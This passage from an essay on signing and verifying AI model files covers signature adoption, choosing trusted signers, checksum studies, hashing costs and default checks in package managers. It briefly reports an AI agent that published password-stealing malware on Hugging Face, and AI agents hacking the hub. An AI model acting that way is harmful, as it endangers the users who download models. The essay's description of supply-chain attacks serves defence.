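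All of this describes publishers. The study did not measure whether anyone who downloaded a package checked its signature, and a Java developer can ignore every signature on Maven Central. The Hugging Face figures also end more than a year before the first full release of the model-signing tool. Nobody seems to have published a newer count for the hub, or any count of the OMS signatures on it.

Two recent figures are easy to mistake for the share of models that are signed. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) reports that 17.59 per cent of 5.87 billion Git commits had signatures, almost all of them PGP. Those commits come from software in general, so the figure shows that signing commits is not rare there, but not that model publishers have adopted it. Liu and Tsai report that an outsider could rebuild the files exactly from the recorded information for 0 of 198 popular repositories of quantized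 models, which is a separate matter from whether anyone had signed the files.

Even with an exact count of signed models, we could not work out how many downloads are signed, because a few repositories account for nearly all downloads. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's own figures, in which 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of downloads. If the publishers of those repositories all signed their models, nearly every download would be signed, though the share of signed models would still be tiny. But no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, so if publishers sign only their new releases, many of the most popular files will remain unsigned for some time.

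If registry policy matters as much as Schorlemmer and colleagues think, Hugging Face could do more for signing than any single laboratory. NVIDIA may soon set that policy. It is buying Hugging Face and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026). Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's founder, has made four promises about the hub, which cover open access and support for rival chips but don't mention signatures.

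### The cost of rejecting unsigned models

Once an attacker has deleted model.sig, the deployer sees an ordinary unsigned model, like hundreds of thousands of others.

Some arithmetic shows how little the missing file tells the deployer. Suppose that publishers sign 2 per cent of models, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that attackers strip the signature from one in every thousand of those, which is surely far too many. Out of 100,000 models, 98,000 never had a signature and 2 have lost theirs. An engineer who comes across an unsigned model has about one chance in 49,000 of looking at an attack. The odds change as signing becomes more common:

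| Share of models that publishers sign | Models never signed | Signatures stripped | Chance that an unsigned model lost its signature to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98,000 | 2 | 1 in 49,001 |
| 97.1% (Maven Central's rate) | 2,900 | 97 | 1 in 31 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 99 | 1 in 11 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 | Certain |

A company could refuse all unsigned models. If its engineers chose models at random from the whole hub, this rule would block 98 per cent of their choices, nearly all of them harmless. The engineers would need exceptions immediately, and somebody would soon switch the rule off. How much the rule disrupts work depends on which models the company uses. An insurer that used only signed Granite releases and NVIDIA's models from NGC could enforce the same rule and hardly notice it.

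Most companies would do better to list the publishers known to sign and require a signature only from them. In the example above, this rule would apply to 2,000 models and block the two whose signatures had disappeared, without affecting the other 98,000. The list could be fairly short, since Liu and Tsai found that their 198 popular repositories came from only 61 publishers.

The rule works well only for publishers who sign everything. If a listed publisher forgets to sign one release in a hundred, ten out of eleven alarms are false (third row of the table), even with the exaggerated rate of attacks. NVIDIA, which signs every model it publishes in NGC, is therefore easier to list than a publisher that is still experimenting with signing. OpenSSF recommends a check when a model arrives at a hub, and a hub that did this could ask a publisher who normally signs why the latest upload has no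 signature.

A missing signature can be informative when people have reason to expect one, as a case from ordinary software shows. In December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python project, and released malicious versions of its package. Nesbitt recounts that the first of these came out of the project's own release process and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those versions had no attestations. Investigators used this difference to work out how each version had been released. Requiring attestations from Ultralytics would have stopped the later batch but not the first.

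A list also gives no protection against publishers who are not on it. In November 2026 researchers at the security firm JFrog found that an AI agent had used a new Hugging Face account to publish a fake model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned". Instead of weights, it contained code for stealing passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face showed no warning for a second model from the same account, although it disabled all 13 repositories involved that day. A rule about Meta's official account would not have applied to this account, even though the model's name suggested Llama, so the company would need a separate policy for unfamiliar publishers.

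### Would a deployer notice that a signature had gone?

The email studies predict that most deployers will not notice a missing signature, because ordinary mail programs showed nothing in its place. Hugging Face also shows nothing for unsigned commits. A missing OMS signature is even harder to notice, because it only makes the list of files one line shorter. NGC's badge is more prominent, but a visitor still has to notice that it isn't there. NVIDIA's command-line list makes a missing signature easier to notice, because it has a column for signatures and an unsigned model cannot show "True" in it.

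Deployers also have less reason to be suspicious than the subjects in Garfinkel and Miller's experiment. Those subjects had just received several signed messages from their colleagues, so an unsigned one was unusual, but unsigned models are normal on Hugging Face. The prediction therefore seems at least as likely to hold for someone who browses the hub and downloads a model by hand as it did for email users. Nobody seems to have tested it by removing a signature from a model page and watching what engineers do.

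An engineer who already runs the check will notice if the signature file has been deleted. IBM's command specifies model.sig by name, so the program stops with an error if the file is missing, whereas a mail program simply displays an unsigned message. A deployer who has never run the command won't see that error, and other software is unlikely to alert them to the deletion. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), a paper on checking models as they load into a graphics processor, states that existing machine-learning systems do not verify where their models and data came from.

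An engineer's chance of noticing a missing signature also depends on where it was removed. If somebody deletes model.sig from the insurance company's file store, the file is still on Hugging Face, and an engineer who checks the page can see that the company's copy is incomplete. An attacker who controls the hub can also remove the file from the page, along with any badge or sentence in the description that mentions signing. This is a realistic worry, since AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). A company that keeps its own list of publishers who sign, stored where the hub cannot change it, would still know that the signature should be there.

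## Deciding whose signature to accept

After finding model.sig beside a Granite model, the engineer has to decide whose signature to accept, because an attacker can produce a valid signature for an altered copy. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature does not guarantee that the signer "should have signed the given message".

The engineer has to know whose key made the signature and whether that person is allowed to release the model. Designers of signing systems have worked mostly on the first problem. Donald Stufft, an administrator of PyPI, the Python package registry, raised the second on a mailing list. He asked how people would know he was allowed to release pip, the program that installs Python packages, even if they had a perfect way to confirm that a key was his. Warsaw (2016), in *PyPI and GPG Signatures*, answered that he would hope to find this information on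 the project's home page, but admitted that the home page of his own project, Mailman, did not have it.

### Three ways to tie a key to a name

If IBM signed Granite with PGP, the engineer would first need IBM's public key. Brockmeier (2024), in *Python PGP proposal poses packaging puzzles*, describes the web of trust, PGP's traditional safeguard against keys made in someone else's name. Somebody meets the key's owner, looks at a passport, compares the key's fingerprint and signs the key. If the engineer already has that person's key and trusts them to have checked carefully, the engineer can accept IBM's key.

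Few engineers at an insurance company have such an acquaintance, and the parties where people signed one another's keys have become rarer. The public keyservers were also easy to sabotage. Because they never deleted anything, an attacker could make someone else's key unusable by attaching enough junk signatures to it (hboeck, 2019). After a series of attacks on the keyservers, the Linux kernel developers set up their own system for maintaining their web of trust.

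With certificates, an authority checks the name, and the engineer needs only a list of authorities to trust. Websites work this way. Merrill, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2023) note in *Speranza* that a few hundred trusted entries are enough for hundreds of millions of domains. Microsoft's Authenticode does the same for Windows programs, though its authorities typically charge for certificates, which keeps many hobbyists out. An authority may legitimately certify another company with a name like IBM's, so the engineer still has to know exactly which name to expect.

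Sigstore provides a free, automatic certificate authority that identifies signers by a login account instead of a company name. Merrill and colleagues observe that neither plain signatures nor certificate systems, including Sigstore, determine whose signature to accept for a particular piece of software, so someone has to supply that rule separately.

### How PyPI gave up PGP signatures

For years PyPI let publishers upload a PGP signature with each package, but it left users to find the publisher's key elsewhere and decide whether to trust it. PyPI stopped accepting signatures in May 2023, as Stufft announced in *Removing PGP from PyPI*. Uploads that included a signature still succeeded, but PyPI silently ignored the signature.

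The decision followed an audit by William Woodruff, who worked at the security consultancy Trail of Bits. He had a stake in Sigstore, a rival to PGP, because he maintained its Python client (Woodruff, 2023, *Ergonomic codesigning for the Python ecosystem*). The audit covered the roughly 50,000 signatures that publishers had uploaded in the previous three years, which were made with 1,069 different keys. Woodruff looked for each key on the major public keyservers and examined the ones he found. He counted a key as "meaningfully" verifiable if its signature was valid, it had not expired, and it was bound to identity information that could help a user tell whether it was the right key.

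About 30 per cent of the keys were not on the major keyservers. Nearly half of the others had expired or had never been properly linked to an identity. That left about 385 keys, 36 per cent of the total. For these, a user would still have had to find out whether the person named on the key was entitled to release the package. Stufft added that even if all 50,000 signatures had been made with good keys, they would cover only 0.3 per cent of the files. Keeping the feature was not a massive burden, he wrote, but developers had to allow for it whenever they changed how PyPI stored files.

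The 36 per cent is a share of keys. A publisher can make thousands of signatures with one key, so the share of signatures that users could verify may have been quite different. The first post in *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, a thread on Python's forum, confuses the two shares when it says that unverifiable keys had made nearly two thirds of the past year's signatures. Schorlemmer and colleagues counted signatures and found that about half of PyPI's were valid in 2023. The audit did not measure how many users ever checked a signature, but it does show that a user who relied on the keyservers could not have verified signatures made with most of the keys.

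Several people who used the signatures objected in the forum thread. A member of the OpenStack community, which develops cloud-computing software, said that PyPI's administrators had hinted for years that they would remove the feature, so OpenStack had decided to publish its signatures on a separate site. Signing had been more common earlier, at 4 per cent of uploads in 2016, according to a participant who had counted the signatures then but had not checked how many were valid. Another objector thought the totals were irrelevant because some users relied on a small set of packages whose signers they had validated themselves, not necessarily with a keyserver. Barker (2023), a developer, agreed that PyPI's support for PGP was poor but wanted to keep it until Sigstore was ready to replace it.

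The objectors have a point about the method. A packager who got a key directly from a project could verify all of the project's signatures, even if the key was missing from the keyservers and would therefore have failed the audit. But PyPI serves a huge public that has no such arrangements, and the signatures did little for those users. A company that deploys models is more like the packager. It gets its models repeatedly from the same few publishers, so it is practical for the company to find out once who signs for each.

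The removal also created work for conscientious publishers. *Issue 2551279* (2023) records how the maintainer of Roundup, an issue tracker, moved its signatures and instructions to the project's website. The maintainer also tried to replace an old copy of the project's key on a public keyserver, but a search immediately afterwards still returned the old copy, which was due to expire that year.

### What account names make easier

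With Sigstore, Roundup's maintainer would have had no long-lived key to renew or publish. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation has proposed replacing the PGP signatures on releases of Python itself with Sigstore's. In an article that PyCoder's Weekly shared, he wrote that a release manager using Sigstore only has to click a button to log in. In the discussion that Brockmeier describes, he argued that verifiers also benefit because they no longer have to fetch keys that may be unavailable or out of date.

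For *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 security practitioners from 13 companies. Thirteen of the 17 said their organisations used Sigstore. Eight mentioned ease of use as an advantage. One would rather know that a colleague's GitHub identity had signed something than keep track of a key. Kalu and colleagues think the older PGP studies, whose subjects were less expert, have limited bearing on software signing.

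However, their interviews do not show that engineers choose the right signer, because the researchers asked people about their tools and did not watch anyone check a signature. They also found many interviewees through contacts in the signing community, and some of the interviewees' companies had helped build Sigstore. Even these people said that much of the verification was not automatic. Hardly any of them mentioned monitoring the public log, which Sigstore relies on to expose account misuse.

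The deployer still has to learn the account name. For Granite it is Granite.Preview@ibm.com, with IBM's own login service as the provider. Nobody could work that out from the name of the company or the model, and an impostor's account called Granite.Release would look just as convincing. Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing software, is signed by an even more obscure account, keyless@projectsigstore.iam.gserviceaccount.com. Few people would recognise that address, and users have to copy it from Sigstore's documentation before they can verify Cosign.

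IBM prints the Granite address in lower case in its explanation but with capitals in the command below it. If the program treats capital and lower-case letters as different, an engineer who copies the lower-case version will see the check fail even though nobody has changed the model.

Cosign did not always require users to specify whose signature they expected. Sigstore's *Cosign 2.0 Released!* announced that users would have to enter the expected signer's account name and login provider, because it is critical to specify whom they trust. This stops people from accepting a signature by just anybody, but a user can still satisfy the program by typing in whatever name the download page supplies.

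### Edited pages, lookalikes and reused names

Suppose an attacker takes over IBM's page on Hugging Face, replaces the weights, signs the new files from another account, and edits the page to give a verification command that names that account. An engineer who runs the command will see "Verification succeeded". Taking the account name from the signature bundle gives the same result, because the attacker supplied the bundle too. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a trap, in which people download software from a source and then rely on the same source for instructions on verifying it. An engineer who reads the instructions on IBM's own documentation site avoids the trap, because somebody who controls Hugging Face can't edit that site.

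An attacker can impersonate a publisher without breaking into anything. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Soon afterwards a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, The Hacker News (2026) reported. It told users to run a script, which installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. The repository reached the top of the hub's trending list within 18 hours, and CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026) reports 244,000 downloads before its removal. The number of victims may be far smaller. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* reports that most of the repository's 667 likes came from automated accounts, and the attackers could have inflated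 the downloads in the same way.

Requiring every model to have a valid signature would not have stopped this attack. The attackers could have signed the files from their own account and added that account's name to the copied description. Only a user who knew OpenAI's real signing account could have caught them, and OpenAI does not seem to have announced one.

In *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, 5stars217 (2024) found that any user could easily set up a false organisation on Hugging Face under any unused name and invite a company's staff to join it. The invitation came from Hugging Face. If employees accepted and uploaded their models, the attacker could read and change those models. 5stars217 had found no more effective way to get malicious models in front of people.

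An attacker can even acquire the publisher's exact name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) explain in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name again and upload a different model under the old address. Downloads fail between the deletion and the new registration, which may alert users. But if the publisher transferred its models to another organisation before deleting its account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new owner, so downloads keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same line of code fetches the attacker's model.

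Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that run models for customers. Both still offered models whose publishers had left Hugging Face. The researchers registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing code that connected back to a computer they controlled, and gained access to the environments where the services ran the models. They told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have left Hugging Face.

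A deployer who had recorded the original publisher's Sigstore account would have been safe, because whoever takes over the hub name can't log in to the old signing account. This protection depends on keeping the hub account and the signing account separate. If a hub signs uploads itself under the uploader's hub name, as in Kaggle's prototype, the new owner of a reused name might get signatures that look like the old owner's.

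### Fixing the name in advance

A deployer can settle the expected identity before an attack in several ways, but they do not all stop the same attacks.

| Remedy | Attacker edits the hub page | Lookalike publisher | Reused publisher name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record ("pin") the identity at the first download | Works if the first download was genuine | Does not help | Works if the first download was genuine |
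| Look up the identity through a second channel | Works unless the attacker controls that too | Works only if the engineer looks up the real publisher | Works |
| Have the hub record who may sign | Works only if outsiders watch the record | Does not help | Works only if the record outlives the account |
| Keep one list for the whole organisation | Works | Works if staff may use only listed publishers | Works |

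Pinning is the simplest option, since the deployer doesn't have to ask anybody. It is the key continuity that Garfinkel and Miller tested, with an account name instead of a key. It doesn't protect the first download, and it raises a false alarm whenever a publisher changes its signer for a legitimate reason. PyPI's records give some idea of how often that might happen. Merrill and colleagues found about 9,000 changes to the ownership of existing packages in 2022, and PyPI had about 452,000 packages in May 2023. That is roughly 2 per cent a year, so a company that pinned 50 packages might see one change annually. The estimate is crude, because some changes only add a maintainer, and AI companies may behave differently from Python volunteers. IBM's account name includes "Preview", which suggests that IBM may replace it.

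The second channel can be the publisher's own website or a release announcement. OpenStack's separate site works well for the people who package its software for Linux distributions, because they know where to look, but it is less convenient for everyone else. Stanley (2023), in *OpenStack packages PyPi additional external maintainers audit & cleanup*, quotes a colleague who wanted the signatures on PyPI so that people could validate packages easily. The engineer also has to reach the second channel independently, because a link on a lookalike's page may lead to a lookalike website.

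A hub could decide for its users whose signatures to accept. In Speranza, a system designed by Merrill and colleagues, the registry records who may sign each package, and the verifier's program looks this up in less than a millisecond. Outside monitors check every change to the record, so a hacked registry can't quietly authorise a new signer. Speranza also hides the account names, because proposals to bring Sigstore to the Ruby and Rust package registries had stalled partly over publishing developers' email addresses. As a result, publishers can't search the log for misuse of their own names. That seems a poor trade-off for a company like IBM, which signs from a product address and has little privacy to protect.

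Even a perfect record would not have exposed the false Privacy Filter, since Open-OSS would have been the authorised signer for its own repository. The hub would have to check the organisation behind the name. Hugging Face has a procedure that partly does this. In *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, Kastner (2025) describes trying to claim the name of Debian, a Linux distribution. After contacting Hugging Face, he created a temporary organisation called DebianOrg. As he understood it, the hub would eventually add anyone who had registered with a Debian email address. But he had to start the process himself, and a "debian" organisation already existed with no apparent link to Debian's domain.

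The organisation's own list is the most complete remedy. A specialist finds out each publisher's account name and login provider, confirms them through a second channel and notes where the confirmation came from. A participant in the discussion of *PEP 458* explained that Debian does something similar for its own developers, publishing a collection of their keys that anyone can use to check uploads. A company that already lists the publishers known to sign would need to add only a few columns. The software that applies the list also has to work. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-29778* describes a bug that made the policy tool Kyverno accept any signer if a company had described its trusted signers only by a pattern.

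### Will deployers confirm the name?

The email studies suggest that most deployers will copy the expected identity without confirming it. Experience with Python packages suggests that confirming it is hard even for willing experts. Warsaw, who maintains packages for Debian, wanted to check more signatures but had trouble tracing authoritative keys. He had turned on the check for software he published himself, where he already knew the key. Python has signed its releases with PGP since at least 2001, but Brockmeier reports that Debian's maintainers had never set up a check of those signatures, while Fedora's did check them.

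Deployers will probably copy too, since IBM prints a complete command with the account name filled in. But copying is less harmful here than the prediction implies, because an engineer who takes the command from IBM's website has unintentionally used a second channel, which an attacker on Hugging Face can't change. Copying the command from Hugging Face itself is dangerous. Nobody seems to have studied which page engineers use. A researcher could find out by putting a different account name on a copy of a model page and seeing who questions it.

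The email studies also suggest that deployers will believe a new identity if it comes with a plausible story, because many subjects believed the message from "Sarah". The closest evidence from software concerns uscan, a Debian program that looks for new releases and can check their signatures against a key that the packager has pinned. Stufft told Warsaw that when the check failed, packagers quite often switched it off for that project or put in whatever the new key was. Warsaw said he would try to work out the new signing details. This is weak support for the prediction, because Stufft was arguing against PGP signatures at the time and gave no figures. But the behaviour he describes is easy to understand, since nearly every change of signer is innocent and a packager who accepts them all will almost never be wrong.

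A shared list would at least give the decision to someone other than the engineer who is waiting for the model. The person who maintains the list can write to the publisher at an address the company already has, and keep the old entry until the publisher replies. It is unknown whether specialists would do this, and the Thunderbird experts' mistakes are a reason not to assume they would.

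## Comparing hashes and running the check by hand

Once the engineer knows which account should have signed the model, somebody has to run the check. Nobody seems to have watched engineers do this with a signed model. The closest experiments used checksums, which are hashes that a developer publishes beside a download. Users have to compare the published hash by eye with the hash of the file they received. The model-signing program makes that comparison for them, which rules out some of the mistakes in these experiments but not others.

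### Forty students and one false checksum

*A Study on the Use of Checksums for Integrity Verification of Web Downloads* (Meylan, Cherubini and colleagues, 2020) tracked the eye movements of 40 students in Lausanne as they installed four programs. The researchers told the students only that they were studying how people download applications. For each program, the students typed a ready-made command to compute the file's checksum, then compared the result with the checksum on the web page. Then they ran the program and noted details such as its version number, a task the researchers added to draw attention away from the checksums.

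Each checksum had 64 hexadecimal digits. For the third program, the experimenters changed all but the first ten and last ten. Fifteen of the 40 students did not notice. The instructions had told them to compare the two strings, so Meylan and colleagues think people at home might do worse.

Twelve of the students already knew about checksums, but they were not significantly better at catching the false one. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that engineers would compare hashes more carefully because they understand them.

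The students looked most at the beginning of each checksum. In the window showing the computed checksum, their eyes rested about 25 times on the first quarter of the string and 11 times on the last. Those who caught the false checksum typically looked back and forth between the two windows about ten times, and in one case 26 times. Those who missed it usually stopped after the first few characters. They were just as hasty with the three genuine checksums, spending an average of 4 seconds on the computed string, compared with nearly 16 for the students who caught the false one.

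An attacker can exploit this habit by making small changes to an altered file until the first ten digits of its hash match the original's. Matching all 64 digits is not feasible, but each digit has 16 possible values, so matching ten takes about 16¹⁰ attempts, or roughly a trillion, which modern hardware can manage fairly easily. Matching the last ten digits as well takes about a trillion times as many. Meylan and colleagues think that matching only the first ten would probably have worked equally well. Model weights would suit this attack, since an attacker can slightly change a few of several billion numbers without anyone noticing a difference in the model's behaviour.

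### Other formats for comparing by eye

In *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016) tested a similar task on 1,047 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of a business card and a phone side by side, each showing a key fingerprint, and judged whether the fingerprints matched. Each participant made 40 comparisons that counted, including four attacks that used a near match. The table shows how often people accepted a near match as genuine.

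| Format of the fingerprint | Near matches missed | Average time per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal digits | 10.4% | 11.2 s |
| Words from the PGP list | 8.8% | 13.0 s |
| Letters and digits (Base32) | 8.5% | 10.2 s |
| Decimal digits | 6.3% | 10.6 s |
| Words from the Peerio list | 5.8% | 8.7 s |
| Generated sentences | 3.0% | 12.3 s |

Sentences did significantly better than hexadecimal digits, the usual format for checksums. Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. In another test with 400 people, dividing the hexadecimal digits into groups of different sizes did not significantly change how many attacks they missed.

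Participants in Dechand and colleagues' study missed 10 per cent of the hexadecimal attacks, compared with 38 per cent in Lausanne, but the Lausanne task was harder. Its checksums were more than twice as long as Dechand's fingerprints, which would have had 28 hexadecimal digits. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* reports that serious errors rise significantly with length. Dechand and colleagues also told participants that the codes protected against eavesdroppers, and they excluded anyone who failed the attention tests.

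*Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* reports an even wider range of results. In its experiment with 661 people, a simulated attack succeeded 6 per cent of the time with the best format and 72 per cent with the worst. So there is no typical error rate for comparing hashes by eye that we could apply to engineers.

### Checking without instructions

The laboratory tests could not show whether people would check a file if nobody asked them to. Meylan and colleagues therefore followed 134 people, nearly all of them students, for four months. Everyone installed a browser extension that recorded their visits and downloads, searched each page for a checksum and compared any it found with the downloaded file. Only 59 participants, chosen at random, saw the result.

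The participants made 657,608 page visits. The extension found a string that looked like a checksum on 153 of these pages, which is the 0.02 per cent in the paper's introduction. But 43 of the strings were not checksums, and some of the others belonged to files that the extension could not or did not check. Only 70 pages linked to a program and named the hash function, which is apparently the source of the 0.01 per cent in the abstract. That figure is a share of all the pages visited, most of which probably had nothing to install, although the abstract describes it as a share of the websites that link to programs.

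The participants downloaded about 2,000 programs and compressed archives, and the extension found a usable checksum for 17 of them, a little under 1 per cent. The share that came with a checksum may be higher, because the extension missed checksums in separate files. In an earlier survey of 20 popular programs that came with checksums or signatures, it worked on only seven of the download pages. All 17 files matched their checksums, so no participant came across a real attack that a check would have exposed.

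When participants opened a page with a checksum, the extension sometimes asked whether they had noticed it. In 28 of 35 answers they had not, and in three they were unsure. Only one participant gave a nearly correct explanation of what the string was for, and another suggested that it was a serial number. The extension also asked what people would do with a newly downloaded file before opening it. In 124 of 155 answers, they said they would simply open it. One person mentioned comparing hashes, but only for developers they did not trust.

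The students were no less informed than the general public. Cherubini, Meylan and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Usable Checksums*, surveyed 2,000 internet users in the United States. About 23 per cent remembered seeing a checksum, but only 5.2 per cent picked its correct use from a list, and some of those may have guessed. Just 1.7 per cent said they checked their downloads. For 18 per cent, a checksum on a download page would be a reason to distrust the site and look elsewhere. (This paper also reports the laboratory test with the 40 students, so the two papers do not provide independent evidence of the 38 per cent error rate.)

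Developers had not made the check easy to learn. Only six of the 20 download pages in the earlier survey, from the same paper, explained how to verify a file or why anyone should.

### What the automatic warning changed

At the end of the four months, Meylan and colleagues asked the participants to install two programs from the study's own website, one of which had a false checksum. In the group that saw the extension's results, the extension deleted that file and displayed a warning that somebody had very likely modified it. Participants who wanted to install it anyway had to click "Download again (dangerous)".

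The extension solved the problem of comparing digits, but 36 of the 48 people who saw its warning still installed the file, while the other 12 gave up. Of the 69 people who got no warning, 65 installed the program and the other four misunderstood the instructions. Most of those who forced the download despite the warning did so because they trusted the university. Their trust was reasonable, since the university had asked them to install the program and meant them no harm. The experiment may therefore make people look more reckless than they would be with a stranger's file.

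The people who saw the extension's results also rated their computers as more secure than the others did, at 5.0 compared with 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Most of the people who saw the results had just overridden the extension's warning, so they may have felt safer than they were.

### Which mistakes a signing command prevents

The model-signing program compares every digit of every hash, so it rejects a file whose hash matches only in the first ten digits. The error that 15 of the 40 students made cannot happen. This is a large gain for models, because publishers often split the weights into many files. An engineer checking a 30-file model by eye would have to compare 1,920 hexadecimal digits.

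The engineer must still remember to run the command. The Lausanne students had written instructions in front of them, while participants in the field study had none and almost never checked. Deployers know far more about software than the American public, so the 1.7 per cent is not a forecast for them. But the model works equally well whether or not anyone has checked it, so nothing reminds a busy engineer who skips the check.

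Checking a signature, unlike checking a checksum, also requires the engineer to enter the right identity for the signer. These experiments provide no evidence about this step because a checksum has no signer. The Lausanne students had to supply only a file name, which was already in the command they received, while IBM's command for Granite has several more entries to get right. Most typing mistakes are harmless because a misspelled account name makes the check fail, but an engineer who copies an attacker's account name could accept a file the attacker signed.

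Finally, somebody has to read the result, and one line of text is much easier to read than 64 digits. Nobody can misjudge it by looking only at the beginning. But the students saw their result almost immediately, while an engineer checking a large model may wait several minutes and could start using the model in the meantime. The engineer could also check one copy of the model and load another, for example if a download tool keeps its own copy elsewhere on the disk.

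### How long the hashing takes

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A program that hashes 1 gigabyte per second needs 140 seconds to hash it. A drive that reads 3 gigabytes per second can read the files in 47 seconds, and this adds little to the total because the program can hash one part while it reads the next. With a slow drive, the program spends most of its time waiting for data.

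Kliukovkin's measurements include an example of each. For a 14-gigabyte model, a separate hashing pass added 13 seconds to a download of just over three minutes. The whole model stayed in memory after the download, so the computer did not have to read it back from disk and could hash slightly more than 1 gigabyte per second. The 140-gigabyte model did not fit in memory, and its disk could read only about 130 megabytes per second. Rereading the files would account for about 18 of the 20 minutes that the separate pass added.

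The choice of hash function matters too. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, an older model of 8.6 gigabytes, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the function. Many processors have special instructions for SHA-256, a common hash function, which make it faster than the alternatives. These are the times that 140 gigabytes would take at the speeds in the various tests:

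| Test | Gigabytes per second | Time for 140 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Kliukovkin, model already in memory | 1.05 | 2 min 13 s |
| Gan and Ghodsi, slowest result on a processor | 0.33 | 7 min |
| Kliukovkin, model on a slow disk | 0.12 | 20 min (measured) |
| Meylan and colleagues, browser extension on a 2014 laptop | 0.115 | 20 min |

Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that a processor can need several minutes for a 100-gigabyte model. They also estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes, or only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. These estimates disagree, and the shorter one is closer to Kliukovkin's speed for a model in memory.

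Graphics processors can hash much faster because they perform thousands of calculations at once. A standard hash function has to work through a file in order, so Gan and Ghodsi divide the model into small blocks, hash many blocks simultaneously, and combine the results in pairs until a single hash remains. For GPT2-XL, this was up to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor with the SHA3 hash function, and up to 52 times as fast with SHA-256. A 52-fold improvement would reduce the 140 seconds to less than three. But the weights were already in the graphics processor's memory when the timing began, so the figures exclude loading time. The method also produces a different hash from the standard one, so it works only if the publisher has signed a hash computed in the same way.

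For an engineer who downloads a model once and keeps it, saving time is a poor reason to skip the check. Even on Kliukovkin's slow disk, the download took nearly twice as long as the hashing, and the engineer can do other work during both. On better hardware, the wait is two or three minutes.

A company that keeps starting new copies of a model to handle extra demand has a stronger case against hashing the files before every start. When a 140-gigabyte model was already stored on the machine, Kliukovkin's system was ready to answer requests in 11.7 seconds, not counting the time a real language model needs to load into a graphics processor. Hashing the files first, at 1 gigabyte per second, would increase that to more than two and a half minutes. The company would do better to have its download software hash the files as they arrive.

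## Making download and deployment software run the check

At many companies, an engineer writes a deployment script once, and the script fetches and starts the model whenever a server needs a copy. If the script includes the signature check, nobody has to remember it, and a failed check can stop the model from starting. This is the most serious objection to using the PGP studies to predict what deployers will do, because in those studies a person had to notice and interpret every signature. The strength of this objection depends on whether deployers' software runs the check by default or only after somebody turns it on.

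### Linux systems check PGP signatures on every update

APT, the program that installs software on Debian and related Linux systems, checks PGP signatures without needing anyone's attention. According to APT's manual, the distribution lists a checksum for every package in index files, lists the checksums of those files in a single "Release" file, and signs that file. When someone installs a program, APT checks the signature and then uses the checksums to verify the package. OMS has a similar design, with one signature over a list of hashes.

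A standard installation contains the public keys for the distribution's own repositories, so most users never have to choose a key. By default, APT refuses to download from an unsigned repository. Users can change a setting to get a warning instead, but if a repository used to be signed and no longer is, APT still reports an error unless they change a second setting. Most people in the email experiments overlooked missing signatures, which APT detects automatically. APT also expects recent authentication information from each repository, which makes it harder for an attacker to serve an old release with its genuine signature.

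On Fedora, another Linux distribution, people normally install packages with dnf or its predecessor yum, which have required valid signatures by default since Fedora began, according to Fedora's *Enforcing signature checking by default*. RPM, the program underneath them, checked a signature if it found one but also installed packages that had none. Anyone who could alter a package could therefore get it past RPM's own check by deleting the signature. RPM 6.0 requires a signature by default, and Fedora planned to adopt this in version 45 by changing one line of configuration. Red Hat Bugzilla records that the change reached Fedora's development branch in February 2026.

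Deployers can't simply copy this arrangement. Debian's users get their standard packages from one organisation, whose keys came with the system, while a deployer gets models from several publishers with different signing accounts. That is more like adding third-party repositories to APT, where users have to obtain the keys themselves. According to the manual, the chain of trust breaks if they can't do so securely. A model hub could take Debian's role by signing everything it distributes, but APT's method does not protect users if someone breaks into the signing server.

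### Docker, npm and PyPI leave the check to the user

Docker Content Trust let people confirm who had published a container image. It was off by default, and users turned it on by setting the environment variable DOCKER_CONTENT_TRUST to 1. They could then download only signed images, and Docker's documentation describes the unsigned ones as "invisible". Docker (2026) reports that fewer than 0.05 per cent of downloads from Docker Hub rely on the feature. Docker plans to shut it down on 8 December 2026, after four trial outages in July and August.

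A shortage of signed images can't be the whole explanation, because Docker signed its own Official Images. But the figure comes from the end of the feature's life. Docker (2025) gave the same figure when it announced the retirement and said that use had declined significantly in recent years, so the share was once higher. By then nobody was maintaining the underlying software, and some users had moved to newer tools such as Cosign, whose checks Docker did not count. People can therefore leave an optional check almost entirely unused, but we can't tell from this figure how much of the neglect was due to the default.

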